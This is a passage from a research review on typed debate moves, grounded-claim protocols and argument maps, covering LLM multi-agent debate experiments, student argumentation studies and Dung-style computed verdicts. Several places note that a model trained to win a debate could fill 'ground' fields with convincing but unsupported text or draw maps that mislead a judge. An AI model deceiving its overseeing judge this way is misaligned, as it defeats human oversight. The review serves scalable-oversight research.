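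Most of the 45 tasks had no single right answer. A newer model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, scored the results from 1 to 10 for qualities such as completeness and reasoning, without being told which system had produced them.

| Type of task | Tasks | Typed system | Free discussion | One model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining partial information | 5 | 9.56 | 9.03 | 9.25 |
| Evidence that arrives late | 5 | 9.24 | 8.45 | 9.60 |
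| Risk analysis | 5 | 8.48 | 7.83 | 8.85 |
| Competing valid positions | 5 | 8.15 | 8.24 | 8.87 |
| Policy | 10 | 8.55 | 8.03 | 8.82 |
| Software architecture | 10 | 8.13 | 5.78 | 8.73 |
| Routine | 5 | 5.39 | 8.58 | 7.88 |
| All | 45 | 8.24 | 7.75 | 8.84 |

On the 40 non-routine tasks, the typed system beat free discussion by 0.95 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 1.54. About three fifths of that lead comes from the ten architecture tasks, where free discussion did very badly. On the other thirty tasks, it was about half a point. Over all 45 tasks, the lead was 0.49 points, which could be due to chance.

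A single model did better than the typed system on all but one type of task, and the typed system used about 62 times as many tokens. Having a Challenger and a label for challenges raised the average number of objections from 1.1 per task in free discussion to 3.8, but the single model's answers listed 7.3.

### What removing the types changed

Prakash then removed parts of the system one at a time. The full system averaged 8.24 across all 45 tasks. Without the typed moves, but with the roles and stages still in place, it averaged 8.32 on only 25 of them. Prakash doesn't say which 25, so the small difference may come from the choice of tasks rather than from dropping the types.

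The choice matters because the five routine tasks lower the full system's average, which is 8.60 without them. The next table shows the full system's expected score on 25 tasks, depending on how many are routine, assuming the tasks are otherwise typical.

| Routine tasks among the 25 | Full system | Change when the types are removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.60 | −0.28 |
| 1 | 8.47 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 8.34 | −0.02 |
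| 3 | 8.21 | +0.11 |
| 5 | 7.96 | +0.36 |

The types would seem to help if the selection contained two or fewer routine tasks, and to do harm if it contained three or more. A proportional selection would contain two or three, so the difference is close to zero.

Chance could easily hide an effect of this size. The scores without types had a spread of ±1.47, apparently a standard deviation, so their average could be off by about ±0.6. Prakash notes that this spread was about twice as large as in the version without roles (±0.68) and suggests that types make results more consistent. A single failed session could also explain the larger spread. If 24 tasks averaged 8.6 with an ordinary spread and a 25th scored 1.5, the average would be 8.32 and the standard deviation about 1.5. Prakash found that some sessions failed because a malformed early output spoiled everything after it.

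The "No Typed Grammar" test also kept some of the typed structure. One stage still required the models to supply support, challenges and counterexamples for each option, and the Challenger kept its role. The result therefore concerns the value of labeling moves that the process already requires. Running both versions on the same 45 tasks and comparing them task by task would remove the problem of the missing list, although 45 tasks would still be a small sample.

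### A named ground for every claim

Wang and Yang changed much less. They had three copies of a model answer medical questions, read each other's answers once, and vote. Their Grounded Debate Protocol keeps this procedure and replaces the prompts with ones that require up to three fields:

- *Claim*: one specific statement that could turn out to be false.
- *Ground*: a named medical fact, mechanism or guideline that supports the claim.
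- *Stance*: agreement with, disagreement with or an extension of a particular claim by another model, with a reason. Disagreement needs a ground of its own.

The models write claims and grounds in their first answers and add stances after reading each other's answers. In Wang and Yang's example, a patient's fasting blood sugar is 140 mg/dL on two occasions. In free discussion, one model writes that metformin "would be appropriate" and that it agrees with the other's reasoning. With the fields, it has to state its rule that two readings of at least 126 mg/dL confirm diabetes, which a judge could look up.

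The typed prompts also had a rule about concessions, which told the models to change an answer only after finding an error of their own or seeing a better ground, not just because others disagreed. Free discussion had no such rule, so the fields alone may not explain the results. Length is less of a concern, since the fields added only about 9% to the text and no extra model calls.

The protocol was meant to make models that agree on an answer also agree on the reasons. In one example, three models recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat, which a vote would count as full agreement, but each explains differently how the drug works, and at most one explanation can be right.

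To measure how well the reasons match, Wang and Yang split the explanations from the models that had voted for the winning answer into steps. Software then matched each step to the closest one in the other model's explanation. Two steps score −1 if a contradiction detector gives a probability above 70% that they conflict. Otherwise, they score the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The alignment score is the average, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

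| | Alignment, MedQA | Alignment, MedThink-Bench | Accuracy, MedQA | Accuracy, MedThink-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate answers and a vote | 0.895 | 0.895 | 83.8% | 41.5% |
| Free discussion | 0.892 | 0.881 | 84.2% | 41.5% |
| Typed discussion | 0.952 | 0.953 | 81.4% | 39.1% |

The figures come from Qwen 2.5 72B on about 500 questions in each set. Alignment scores vary little between questions, so a rise of 0.06 is large relative to that variation. Cohen's d, which divides a difference by the standard deviation, was 1.43 on MedQA and 1.62 on MedThink-Bench, and values above 0.8 usually count as large. With Llama 3.3 70B on 100 MedThink-Bench questions, it was 1.99.

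Wang and Yang report that typed discussion did not raise accuracy. Compared with separate answers and a vote, it lowered accuracy by 2.4 points for Qwen on both sets and by 6.0 points for Llama. Compared with free discussion, which is the better test of typing, accuracy fell by 2.8 and 2.4 points for Qwen and by 4.0 points for Llama. None of these changes was statistically significant, but all were negative, so the experiment gives no sign of a benefit and can't rule out a small loss.

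### Empty agreement and visible contradictions

Wang and Yang also looked at the 50 correctly answered questions with the lowest alignment under each format. In free discussion, a model adopted the majority's answer without giving any reasoning on 11 of the 50 MedQA questions and 15 of the 50 from MedThink-Bench. There were no such cases with typed fields, partly because the format requires a claim and a ground with every answer. A model could still adopt the majority's answer and then write a ground to justify it.

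Cases in which the models relied on contradictory facts rose from 2 to 12 on MedQA and from 1 to 15 on MedThink-Bench. In one case, about a man in shock from internal bleeding, two models first wrote that blood vessel resistance falls, when it actually rises, and then corrected themselves. Wang and Yang think free text would more likely have hidden such an error. A visible error helps a judge by providing something to check, but a majority vote doesn't require anyone to check it, which may be one reason why better-stated grounds did not lead to better answers.

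The reported advantage of typed discussion in producing agreement is less certain. After free discussion, 15.2% of the 500 MedQA questions had no majority answer, compared with 0.4% after typed discussion, and Wang and Yang conclude that free discussion creates disagreement. But free discussion's accuracy of 84.2% means 421 right answers, and only 424 questions had a majority. It seems unlikely that the models got nearly all of those right, when answering separately and voting reached 83.8%. Some of the missing majorities may be answers that the software failed to read, and a fixed format would make such failures rarer without improving the models' reasoning.

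### Whether the format inflates the alignment score

Two texts with the same labels look more alike even if their reasoning differs. Wang and Yang therefore deleted the words "claim", "ground" and "stance" and recalculated the scores. The effect shrank by only 6% to 10%. They also measured the effect of the fields separately from that of the discussion. On MedQA, writing in claims and grounds raised alignment by a d of 0.62 before the models read each other's work, and the discussion with stances added another 1.51.

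The labels are therefore not the main cause, but repetition could be. A model that has to agree or disagree with a specific claim usually restates it, which makes its text more similar to the other model's even if its reasons stay the same. The restated claims remain when the labels are deleted.

A comparison with reasoning steps that medical experts wrote for MedThink-Bench avoids most of this problem, since the experts didn't use the format. Typed discussion's advantage over free discussion was much smaller here (d = 0.32). Models that answered separately, without reading each other's answers, covered 88.8% of the experts' steps, compared with 85.6% in typed discussion and 80.2% in free discussion. The typed fields therefore prevented more than half of the loss that free discussion caused.

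People with medical training also rated how well the reasoning matched in 50 pairs of explanations. Their ratings correlated only weakly with the alignment score (0.26), though the pairs covered a narrow range of scores, which tends to lower a correlation. The score is a rough measure of shared reasoning and doesn't measure whether that reasoning is correct.

### Required grounds on tasks with an answer key

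A stricter rule about grounds was associated with higher accuracy in an experiment on school essays. In *From Diagnosis to Redesign*, Khatri, Cusimano and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5 72B score 72 essays from 1 to 6 in five roles based on Toulmin's layout. One role proposed a score, a second supplied grounds, a third assessed whether the grounds supported the score, a fourth could agree or argue for a higher or lower score, and a judge then decided the score. In the first version, the judge matched the human experts' score on 20 of the 72 essays.

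Khatri and colleagues labelled the moves in every turn and compared accurate debates with inaccurate ones. In accurate debates, the debaters more often justified a score by the official scoring criteria, while inaccurate debates contained more chains of proposals, challenges and replies that were less closely linked to those criteria. An essay that is hard to score would lead to both more challenges and more mistakes, so the challenges may not have caused the errors.

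Khatri and colleagues then changed the prompts in two main ways. The role that assessed the grounds had to name a scoring criterion before applying it, and only the roles for the claim and the rebuttal could propose a score. With these changes, the judge matched the experts on 29 of the 72 essays (40.3%), up from 20 (27.8%). The model, the roles and the scoring criteria stayed the same, so the new rules are the likely cause if the gain is real. But the rules were tested on the same essays that had been used to find the problem. Also, if the two versions had scored separate sets of 72 essays, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 11% of the time. Both versions were typed, so the result favors the new rules over the old ones but doesn't show whether typing works better than free text.

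The new rules also made inaccurate debates cite the criteria almost as consistently as accurate ones. This matters for supervision because a judge who had learned to trust debates grounded in the criteria would have lost that clue.

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *SMADE-IE*, had a separate scoring model check the grounds. Their system labels names and relations in a text. When two models label "Amazon" differently, each fills in a form with a claim, a ground from the sentence, a warrant, further backing and a possible rebuttal. The opponent may attack only the ground and the warrant. The strength of an attack is

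a = σ(γ × (support for the attack − support for the part attacked)),

where the scoring model estimates both kinds of support from the sentence, γ sets how much a difference counts, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. If the sentence supports both equally, a is 0.5. A strong attack lowers the system's confidence in the label. A model may repair a damaged ground, but each repair starts with less credibility than the last, which discourages endless reformulation.

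On three kinds of task, the system beat the strongest earlier methods by an average of 11.4, 3.8 and 14.5 points on an F1 score that gives credit for partly correct answers. On two of the datasets it used 80% to 85% fewer tokens than an earlier multi-agent system, so a typed exchange need not use as much compute as Prakash's. The gains come from the whole system, which also handles easy sentences through a simpler path and limits debate to the two best-supported labels.

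The collaborative debate of Chen and colleagues also had a typed element. Each debater listed two to four decisive tests, marked each side as passing or failing them, and gave the smallest piece of evidence that justified each mark. This gives a judge a short list of things to check. But the debaters also had a different goal from those in competitive debate, so the results don't show what the list contributed.

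### Winning by the rules

Typed moves also let software declare a winner. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) built a debating platform on Prakken's table of moves and replies. A model sorts each sentence into one of six types and updates the commitment stores. Thirteen students and nine systems based on GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium held 192 debates about government intervention in health care, immigration and welfare.

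People who compared excerpts ranked all nine AI systems above every student for persuasiveness. The systems did much worse when ranked by formal results, and the students were competitive. The question had no correct answer, so neither ranking measures truth, but the gap shows that a formal verdict and a reader's impression can favour different speakers.

The formal ranking rewards stubbornness, a weakness it shares with the older philosophical games. A speaker lost by accepting the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own, and if neither speaker did so, the debate was a draw. Models that concede easily will therefore lose often, whatever the quality of their arguments. Prakken's status rule would have avoided this problem.

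### Five versions of the same debate

None of these experiments compares typed and free-form debates using a weaker judge and questions with known answers. Such an experiment would need more than two conditions because a typed format changes several things at once. It tells the debaters what to include, divides their text into parts, enforces the division, and labels the parts for the judge. Five conditions would separate most of these effects.

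| Version | What the debaters write | What the judge reads |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Ordinary text | The text |
| Advice | Ordinary text, with instructions to support each claim and answer each objection | The text |
| Plain fields | The same instructions, with fields called "Part 1", "Part 2" and "Part 3" | The text with the fields |
| Typed | The same instructions, with fields for the move, the claim it addresses and the ground | The text with the labels |
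| Hidden labels | The transcripts from the typed version | The text without the labels |

Comparing the free and advice versions shows how much it helps to ask for good arguments. Comparing the advice and plain-fields versions shows the effect of layout, and comparing the plain-fields and typed versions shows the effect of the types. Hiding the labels separates the types' effect on the judge from their effect on the debaters. The software should return incomplete forms in both the plain-fields and typed versions, so that both get the same number of second attempts.

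The layout alone may have very little effect. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) measured how much an emotional story shifted the decisions of eight models, with and without a fixed output schema. The schema changed the size of the shift by only 0.2 percentage points. However, software could read all of the free-text decisions but only 96% of those in the schema. An experiment on typed debate should keep the debates in which software can't read a form and count whatever verdict the judge reaches, because dropping them would make the typed format look better than it is.

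### Keeping everything else equal

*The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026) varies only the debate protocol. Three models forecast the effect of 20 events on inflation, with five random seeds for each event. Every protocol received the same events, seeds, prompts and models, and the study compared matched pairs of runs. The forecasts converged significantly faster under a protocol that reordered the speakers by quality and silenced the weakest than under the others. The study measured agreement, not accuracy, but its design would suit a test of typed against free-form debate.

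Carro and colleagues used other controls that a new experiment could adopt. Their debaters wrote simultaneously, because earlier work had found that judges can favour whoever speaks second. Each turn was limited to 100 words. In typed debates, this limit should exclude the labels, and the total budget should include rejected drafts. Free-form debaters should get the same number of tokens to revise their own turns.

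The typed and free-form debates must also have the same number of rounds. In *MADRAG* (2026), a judge scored essays after reading arguments from an advocate and a sceptic. Adding a second round sharply reduced the judge's agreement with the reference scores, and showing the judge only the sceptic's side reduced it to nearly zero. A typed format that leads to more rounds or more criticism could therefore change the verdicts for reasons unrelated to its labels.

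Separate conditions should also test whether the judge can see the evidence and whether debaters are under pressure to win. Requiring a ground may help mainly by revealing passages hidden from the judge, as Elasky and colleagues suggest debate itself partly does. Debaters that only follow a prompt may fill in the ground honestly, while those selected or trained to persuade the judge may learn to fill it with whatever looks convincing. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) separately varied factors such as team size and discussion length, using logic puzzles with checkable answers. Such puzzles would also suit a test of typing, because software can check the grounds as well as the final answer.

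The main measure should be the judge's accuracy on a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, with the rate at which the judge accepts wrong answers reported separately. People who don't know the verdicts should also check, in a sample of turns, whether each "challenge" disputes something and whether each ground exists and supports its claim. If the typed format doesn't improve accuracy, this check would show whether the moves failed to help or the models failed to make them.

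### How many judgments it would take

Suppose the judge is right 70% of the time with free debate and 75% with typed debate. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

judgments, where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% chance. With 0.70 and 0.75, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,250 judgments per version.

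| Comparison | Needed per version |
|---|---|
| 70% against 80% | 290 |
| 70% against 75% | 1,250 |
| 70% against 75%, with a correction for making four comparisons | 1,770 |
| 70% against 72% | 8,080 |

Using the same questions in both versions reduces these numbers, because easy and hard questions then affect both equally. The number needed then depends on how often the judge is right in one version and wrong in the other. If that happens on 20% of questions, about 625 questions are enough to detect the five-point difference, and if it happens on 10%, about 310 are enough. In Wang and Yang's comparison of typed and free discussion on MedQA, the reported p-value implies that it happened on about 10% of questions. A weak judge reading two different debates would probably be less consistent than three strong models voting.

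Repeated judgments of the same question add less information than judgments of new questions. If five judges each assess 250 questions and their verdicts on the same question correlate at 0.3, the 1,250 judgments carry only as much information as about 570 independent ones. This limits the human judgments collected by Khan and colleagues, which cover only 47 questions.

Testing whether typed formats help more in one setting than in another requires the most judgments. Detecting a five-point difference between the gain with hidden evidence and the gain with visible evidence would take about 2,500 judgments in each of four conditions, or 10,000 in total.

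This is feasible with model judges. Five versions with 1,250 verdicts each require only 5,000 debates, because the version with hidden labels reuses the typed transcripts. With two debaters, three turns each and 100 words a turn, the debates would total 3 million words. Human judges who took ten minutes per debate would need more than 1,000 hours for all five versions. It would make sense to run all five with model judges first, then give human judges only the comparison that looks most promising, which would take them about 420 hours.

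## What typed moves and argument maps do for people

Teachers tried typed moves on students about two decades before researchers tried them on language models. They wanted students to argue better, so they measured how students argued or how much they learned, and rarely checked whether a discussion ended with the right answer. In most of these experiments the students made the typed moves themselves, so they were in the position of the debaters rather than the judge.

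### Sentence openers

*Designing to Promote Improved Online Educational Argumentation* (McAlister, Ravenscroft and Scanlon, 2004) tested AcademicTalk, a discussion tool based on dialogue games. A student starts each message by choosing one of 41 openers, such as "I disagree because..." or "Is there evidence?...". The tool highlights the openers that fit as replies, but students may choose others.

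The 34 participants were volunteers from an introductory technology course at Britain's Open University. They discussed controversial questions from the course in groups of four or five, 15 of them using AcademicTalk and 19 using plain chat. Except for the figures on off-topic messages, the results below come from 72 episodes that tutors picked as good discussion, so they compare the better parts of the AcademicTalk and plain chat discussions.

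| | AcademicTalk | Plain chat |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic messages | 1% | 24% |
| Moves that reject an argument or call it unconvincing | 17% | 3% |
| Messages that give or request evidence | 14% | 9% |
| Episodes with several rebuttals | about a third | none |

One AcademicTalk group discussed who had contributed most to the early internet. Eric argued for J. C. R. Licklider and Andrew for Vannevar Bush. They debated whether Bush had foreseen networks or only a single machine for organising information, until Andrew accepted Eric's last argument. A chat group discussing the same question agreed on Licklider's merits without comparing him with anyone. McAlister and colleagues suggest that the openers made students feel permitted to disagree, which politeness otherwise discourages.

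AcademicTalk also kept each reply next to the message it answered, which plain chat does not, and this alone could have helped students stay on topic and sustain a dispute. The form of the students' discussion improved, but the study did not test what they learned, and questions like the one about Licklider have no answer key.

### Labels that discouraged criticism

In *Scaffolding collaborative argumentation in asynchronous discussions with message constraints and message labels*, Jeong and Joung (2007) separated the effect of restricting message types from the effect of labelling them. They randomly assigned 38 trainee teachers to three groups, which held five weekly online debates about technology in schools. One group wrote freely. The second had to keep each message to a single type, such as argument, evidence, critique or explanation. The third followed the same rule and also put the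 type in the subject line.

| | Free | One type per message | One type per message, labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical replies per student | 4.92 | 5.21 | 1.80 |
| Replies per student to others' critiques | 1.92 | 2.43 | 0.87 |
| Arguments that drew a critique | 51% | 29% | 16% |

The restriction alone did not significantly change how often students challenged one another. A smaller share of the restricted group's arguments drew a critique, but that group posted almost twice as many arguments as the free group. Adding the labels cut critical replies by about two thirds. Jeong and Joung coded every message themselves, so mislabelled critiques can't explain the drop.

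Jeong and Joung's main explanation is that the label for a critique, "CRIT", made criticism look confrontational. Students also lost their participation points for a debate if they labelled a message wrongly, which may have made them cautious. But each condition had only one group, so one group's habits could have produced the whole difference. Jeong and Joung call their findings inconclusive for this reason. They also measured only the discussion, not learning.

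AcademicTalk also made the function of a message visible, yet its users disagreed more. An opener gives a hesitant student a polite way to begin an objection, whereas a label only marks the message as an objection. That may explain the opposite results, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. Jeong and Joung describe an earlier experiment in which Jeong restricted which types of message students could post in reply to each type, and students then posted more explanations in reply to critiques.

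### Better arguments without more knowledge

Stegmann, Weinberger and Fischer (2007), in *Facilitating argumentative knowledge construction with computer-supported collaboration scripts*, also tested what students learned. In the study, 120 education students at the University of Munich worked in groups of three. Each group had 80 minutes to analyse three cases using a theory about how people explain success and failure. In one case, parents blamed a student's poor results in mathematics on a lack of talent.

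Stegmann and colleagues used two scripts, which are sets of prompts built into the discussion software, to guide students. They randomly gave each group one script, both or neither. The argument script provided separate boxes for a claim, its grounds and its qualifications. The sequence script titled the first message in a thread "Argumentation", the reply "Counterargumentation" and the next reply "Integration", but students could change these titles.

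| | Neither | Argument script | Sequence script | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare claims, with no ground or qualification | 71% | 42% | 73% | 54% |
| Knowledge of the parts of an argument (0 to 6) | 2.1 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Knowledge of argument sequences (0 to 6) | 1.6 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Gain in applying the theory to a new case, in percentage points | 7.1 | 10.8 | 14.3 | 7.4 |

Each script improved what it targeted. The sequence script also increased counterarguments from about 6% to about 18% of messages. Part of the gain in knowledge about argument is unsurprising, because the test asked students to name the components the scripts had shown them.

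The last row comes closest to measuring correct answers, since it compares each student's analysis with one by experts. The differences in that row were not significant, and students with both scripts gained no more than students with neither. But the analysis used only one student from each group, or ten per condition. Each script's effect was therefore tested by comparing 20 students who had it with 20 who didn't, which would probably have missed an effect smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations.

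A larger body of evidence supports the same conclusion. Clearing House Unterricht's *Does computer-supported collaborative learning promote students’ argumentation skills and knowledge acquisition?* (2023) summarises a 2014 meta-analysis by Christof Wecker and Frank Fischer, which combined 12 experiments with 1,235 learners. Compared with no support, computer support for argument improved argument quality by 0.39 standard deviations but did not improve knowledge of the subject (0.00). Scripts improved argument quality more (0.91, from five studies) than argument diagrams did (0.17, from only two).

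Similarly, the Grounded Debate Protocol made language models' reasons more alike without improving their answers. Longer training may do more for people. *Argumentative Reasoning* (Ricco, 2025) reviews research linking skill in argument, including skill gained through training, to deeper learning in subjects such as science. This is an association, though, and students who argue well may have other advantages.

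### How an argument map works

An argument map is a diagram with each claim in its own box and a typed link to the claim it supports or attacks. In *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018), the software marks a reason with a green bracket labelled "because" and an objection with a red one labelled "however". Claims that support a conclusion only in combination are co-premises and share a bracket. The map also includes unstated claims that the argument needs.

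In the dialogue under Prakken's rules, Alice argued that her program works because it passed its tests. In words, a map of that argument, with the objection that Bob missed, looks like this:

- The program sorts every list correctly.
  - Because:
    - The program passed all of its 500 tests.
    - (Unstated) A program that passes these tests sorts every list correctly.
      - However:
        - None of the tests contains a repeated name.
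        - (Unstated) A program can pass tests without repeated names and still sort repeated names wrongly.

The objection attaches to the unstated premise. Bob could accept the test results and still reject the conclusion. He wouldn't have learned about the repeated names from the map, but he would have seen the sentence he needed to question.

In *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking* (2004), Twardy found that students' most common mistake was drawing co-premises as separate reasons. "Socrates is human" supports "Socrates is mortal" only together with "All humans are mortal". Drawing them as separate reasons wrongly implies that one could still support the conclusion if the other were false.

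His course taught two checks devised by the philosopher Neil Thomason. The first requires every significant term in the conclusion to appear in each reason for it. The second requires every significant term in a premise to appear again in a co-premise or in the conclusion. Alice's test results fail the first check because they don't mention "every list", so she has to add the missing premise. A nonsensical argument can easily pass the first check. For example, "Socrates is a man" and "All elephants are mortal" contain both terms of the conclusion "Socrates is mortal" but don't support it. The second check catches this pair because "man" and "elephants" each appear only once.

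An argument map shows the structure of an argument rather than the course of a conversation, so it has no equivalent of a query, a concession or a retraction. Its benefits are therefore evidence for stating grounds and objections explicitly, but not for using a whole vocabulary of moves.

### Courses built around mapping

Most research on argument mapping tests whether a semester of practice improves students' critical thinking. The best-known course came from the University of Melbourne, where the philosopher Tim van Gelder developed the teaching method, the materials and the Reason!Able software. Students took the multiple-choice California Critical Thinking Skills Test at the beginning and end of the course. *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015) reports that their scores rose by about 20%, or 0.87 standard deviations.

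There was no control group. The effect size compares the same students before and after, so it includes anything else that improved their scores over the semester, such as other courses and practice with the test. It is not comparable with an effect size that measures the difference between trained and untrained groups.

The gains might also have come from van Gelder's enthusiasm, since he had taught the course himself. To test this, Twardy, a sceptic from Monash University, took over the lectures for a class of about 135. The class gained 0.72 standard deviations, compared with an average of about 0.8 in earlier years, so the method didn't depend on van Gelder as lecturer. But he still led two of the nine discussion groups and had written the course materials, so the test didn't completely remove his influence.

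*Does Philosophy Improve Critical Thinking Skills?* (Álvarez Ortiz, 2007) combined 119 results from 52 studies of undergraduates. The table shows the average gain over one semester, in standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval.

| Type of course | Gain | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Critical thinking with intensive mapping practice | 0.78 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| Critical thinking with mapping | 0.68 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
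| Critical thinking taught by philosophers without mapping | 0.34 | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| Critical thinking taught in other departments | 0.40 | 0.08 to 0.71 |
| Philosophy | 0.26 | 0.12 to 0.39 |
| Other subjects, with no critical thinking | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.17 |

The first two rows overlap, since the numbers of results add up to 119 only if the second row includes the courses in the first. Van Gelder conceived and supervised the analysis, a master's thesis that began with data his team had collected. All the figures are gains from before to after, and students in courses with more mapping also got more practice of every kind. In a later pool of 26 studies, van Gelder found an average gain of about 0.7, and 0.85 in the 15 courses that used mapping most intensively. He estimated that mapping courses add about 0.6 to the gain students would make in a semester at university anyway.

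### How much the test and the design matter

Before-and-after studies tend to give higher figures, but the difference is too small to explain gains of this size. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023) reports results from a 2015 meta-analysis of critical thinking courses in general, led by Philip Abrami. The average effect was 0.39 in before-and-after studies of a single group, 0.33 in comparisons without random assignment, and 0.30 in randomised experiments. If the gains from intensive mapping shrank in the same proportion, 0.78 would become 0.60.

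The choice of test may matter more. Cullen and colleagues point out that the two versions of the California test share identical or barely changed questions, so students who take both see some questions twice. In studies where students also took logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, the effects on those questions were a third as large. At that rate, a gain of 0.78 would fall to 0.26.

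van der Brugge (2018), in *The Use of Argument Mapping in Improving Critical Thinking*, concludes that most tests designed for critical thinking fall short of the usual standards for psychological tests. Where they do measure something reliably, it may be little more than intelligence or careful reading.

Van Gelder wrote in 2015 that nobody had run a large randomised trial comparing a course that used argument mapping with a similar course that didn't. Chang, Lin and Hwang (2025) reviewed research on argument diagrams across disciplines and still listed experimental validation as future work.

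### Logical reasoning at Princeton

The study by Cullen and colleagues is stronger because it used the LSAT questions and had a comparison group. Between 2013 and 2017, 105 first-year students at Princeton University took a 12-week seminar in which they mapped arguments from philosophy papers. Another 56 first-year students took the same tests but not the seminar.

The seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly at the end than at the beginning, and the comparison group answered 0.5 more. The difference of 2.1 questions is 0.71 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04). However, the seminar students started with lower scores, and low scorers tend to improve more. After adjusting for this, Cullen and colleagues estimated the seminar's advantage at 1.5 questions.

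In a second comparison, a grader who didn't know which students had taken the seminar marked essays by 15 seminar students and 44 students from a philosophy lecture course. Both groups had the same readings and topics. The seminar students' essays scored 0.87 standard deviations higher on a combined measure of structure, accuracy and understanding.

Students applied for the seminar and were not admitted at random. Cullen and colleagues reduced this selection bias by recruiting a comparison group mainly from students who had wanted a place but hadn't got one. The difference in practice was harder to address. Seminar students spent about five and a half hours a week on exercises and three hours in class, a total of roughly 100 hours over the semester. They also received detailed feedback every week, while the comparison group had no training in analysing arguments. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge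 that they can't tell how much of the gain came from the diagrams. An equally intensive course using ordinary prose might have worked as well.

### Reading a map that someone else drew

A judge in an AI debate reads an argument that someone else has divided into parts. There is far less research on this than on people who spend a semester drawing argument maps.

Cullen and colleagues described a suitable experiment, which they were still running when they published. Participants learn to analyse arguments from either diagrams or prose, then read short texts and answer multiple-choice questions about each argument's structure. While answering, one group can consult a finished map, and the other a verbal description with the same content. If the first group does better, the diagram itself must have helped. That would show that maps help readers see how an argument works, but not that they help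 readers tell whether its conclusion is true.

*Reasoning on conflicting information* (2022) gave young adults a task closer to a judge's. They read a set of conflicting arguments, drew a diagram of which ones attacked which, and decided which to accept. The study compared their decisions with the predictions of a formal theory of argument, of the kind software can use to compute a verdict. A judge can agree with such a theory and still be wrong. In the dialogue about the sorting program, a judge who followed the formal rules perfectly would have accepted Alice's false claim.

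A reader also depends on whoever drew the map or wrote the labels. In Jeong and Joung's labelled group, only 52% of the students' labels matched those of a trained coder, so a reader who relied on them would often have misunderstood a message's purpose. Trained coders also disagree with each other. In Stegmann and colleagues' study, coders' agreement on claims, grounds and counterarguments had a median kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement.

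The mistake Twardy saw most often would be especially harmful in a debate. Suppose Alice draws her test results and her assumption about the tests as two separate reasons. If Bob refutes the assumption, the map still shows the test results as a reason for her claim. A judge who trusts the map may conclude that the claim still has support when it has none. Alice might draw the map this way by accident, but a model trained to win could learn to do it. A protocol that uses maps would therefore have to let the opponent challenge the links as well as the claims.

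### From students to model debaters

Some of the benefits for students depend on problems that model debaters may not have. If openers work by overcoming politeness, they should do little for a debater already instructed to attack the other side. They might do more in multi-agent discussion, where models often give up right answers to agree with the group, but we can't tell from experiments on students. A label that embarrasses a student into silence also may not affect a model the same way.

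The gap between the form and the content of an argument is more likely to carry over to models, because it doesn't depend on shyness. Students filled in the boxes for grounds and wrote more counterarguments without learning more about the subject. A model, like a student, can fill in a box labelled "ground" without giving a good one. Students also used only 68% of the prompts in the Munich scripts as intended and ignored 24%, whereas software can make a model fill in every field.

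The mapping courses are more relevant to human judges than to the debaters. They suggest that people can get better at analysing arguments through long practice with feedback, and a judge could use that skill on debates written in ordinary text. To test this, researchers could randomly assign judges to a mapping course, an equally long course on prose arguments, or no training. All three groups would then judge the same free-form debates about questions with known answers. If the two trained groups did equally well and both did better than the untrained group, the practice would have helped and the maps would have been unnecessary.

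## From the transcript to the verdict

Either a judge reads the transcript of a finished debate and decides who won, as in most of the experiments so far, or software computes the winner from the links between arguments, as with Prakken's reply rules. A computed verdict is repeatable, and a debater can't sway it with a confident tone. But if the software uses only those links, it can't distinguish true arguments from false ones.

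### Computing a winner from attacks

Most methods of this kind go back to *On the acceptability of arguments*, which the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. Dung reduced a dispute to a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which, and ignored their content. A group of arguments defends an argument if it attacks every one of that argument's attackers. The most cautious way to pick the winning arguments is called the grounded extension, and software builds it in three steps:

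1. Accept every argument that has no attackers.
2. Add every argument that the accepted ones defend.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to add.

Suppose Alice and Bob argue about the sorting program again, and this time the program really does work.

| Argument | Speaker | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A: The program sorts every list correctly, because it passed 500 tests | Alice | none |
| B: It doesn't, because an error log records a crash | Bob | A |
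| C: It doesn't, because a user reported missing names | Bob | A |
| D: The log and the report prove nothing, because both concern an earlier version | Alice | B and C |

D has no attackers, so the software accepts it first. D attacks B and C, A's only attackers, so it defends A, and the software accepts A too. B and C stay out because nothing attacks D. The grounded extension contains A and D, so Alice wins with a true claim.

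Bob now adds a fifth argument, E, which attacks D. He says that the log and the report concern the current version because both files carry this week's date. That is only the date someone copied the files, but Alice has no turns left to explain this. E has no attackers, so the software accepts it. E defends B and C by attacking D, so the software accepts them too and rejects A. A single false argument has reversed a correct verdict, although the software made no mistake. If Alice had one more turn to explain the date, the software would accept A and D again.

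When every argument replies to just one earlier argument, these steps give the same result as Prakken's "in" and "out". Dung's framework also allows loops. If two expert opinions contradict each other and nothing else attacks either, the grounded extension contains neither. A supervisor may prefer no verdict to a guess, but a losing debater could exploit this by contradicting the opponent's best argument.

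Most typed moves have no direct counterpart in such a framework. A challenge that states a ground becomes an attack, but a concession matters only if it removes an argument or an attack. A query has no effect unless its answer leads to a new argument.

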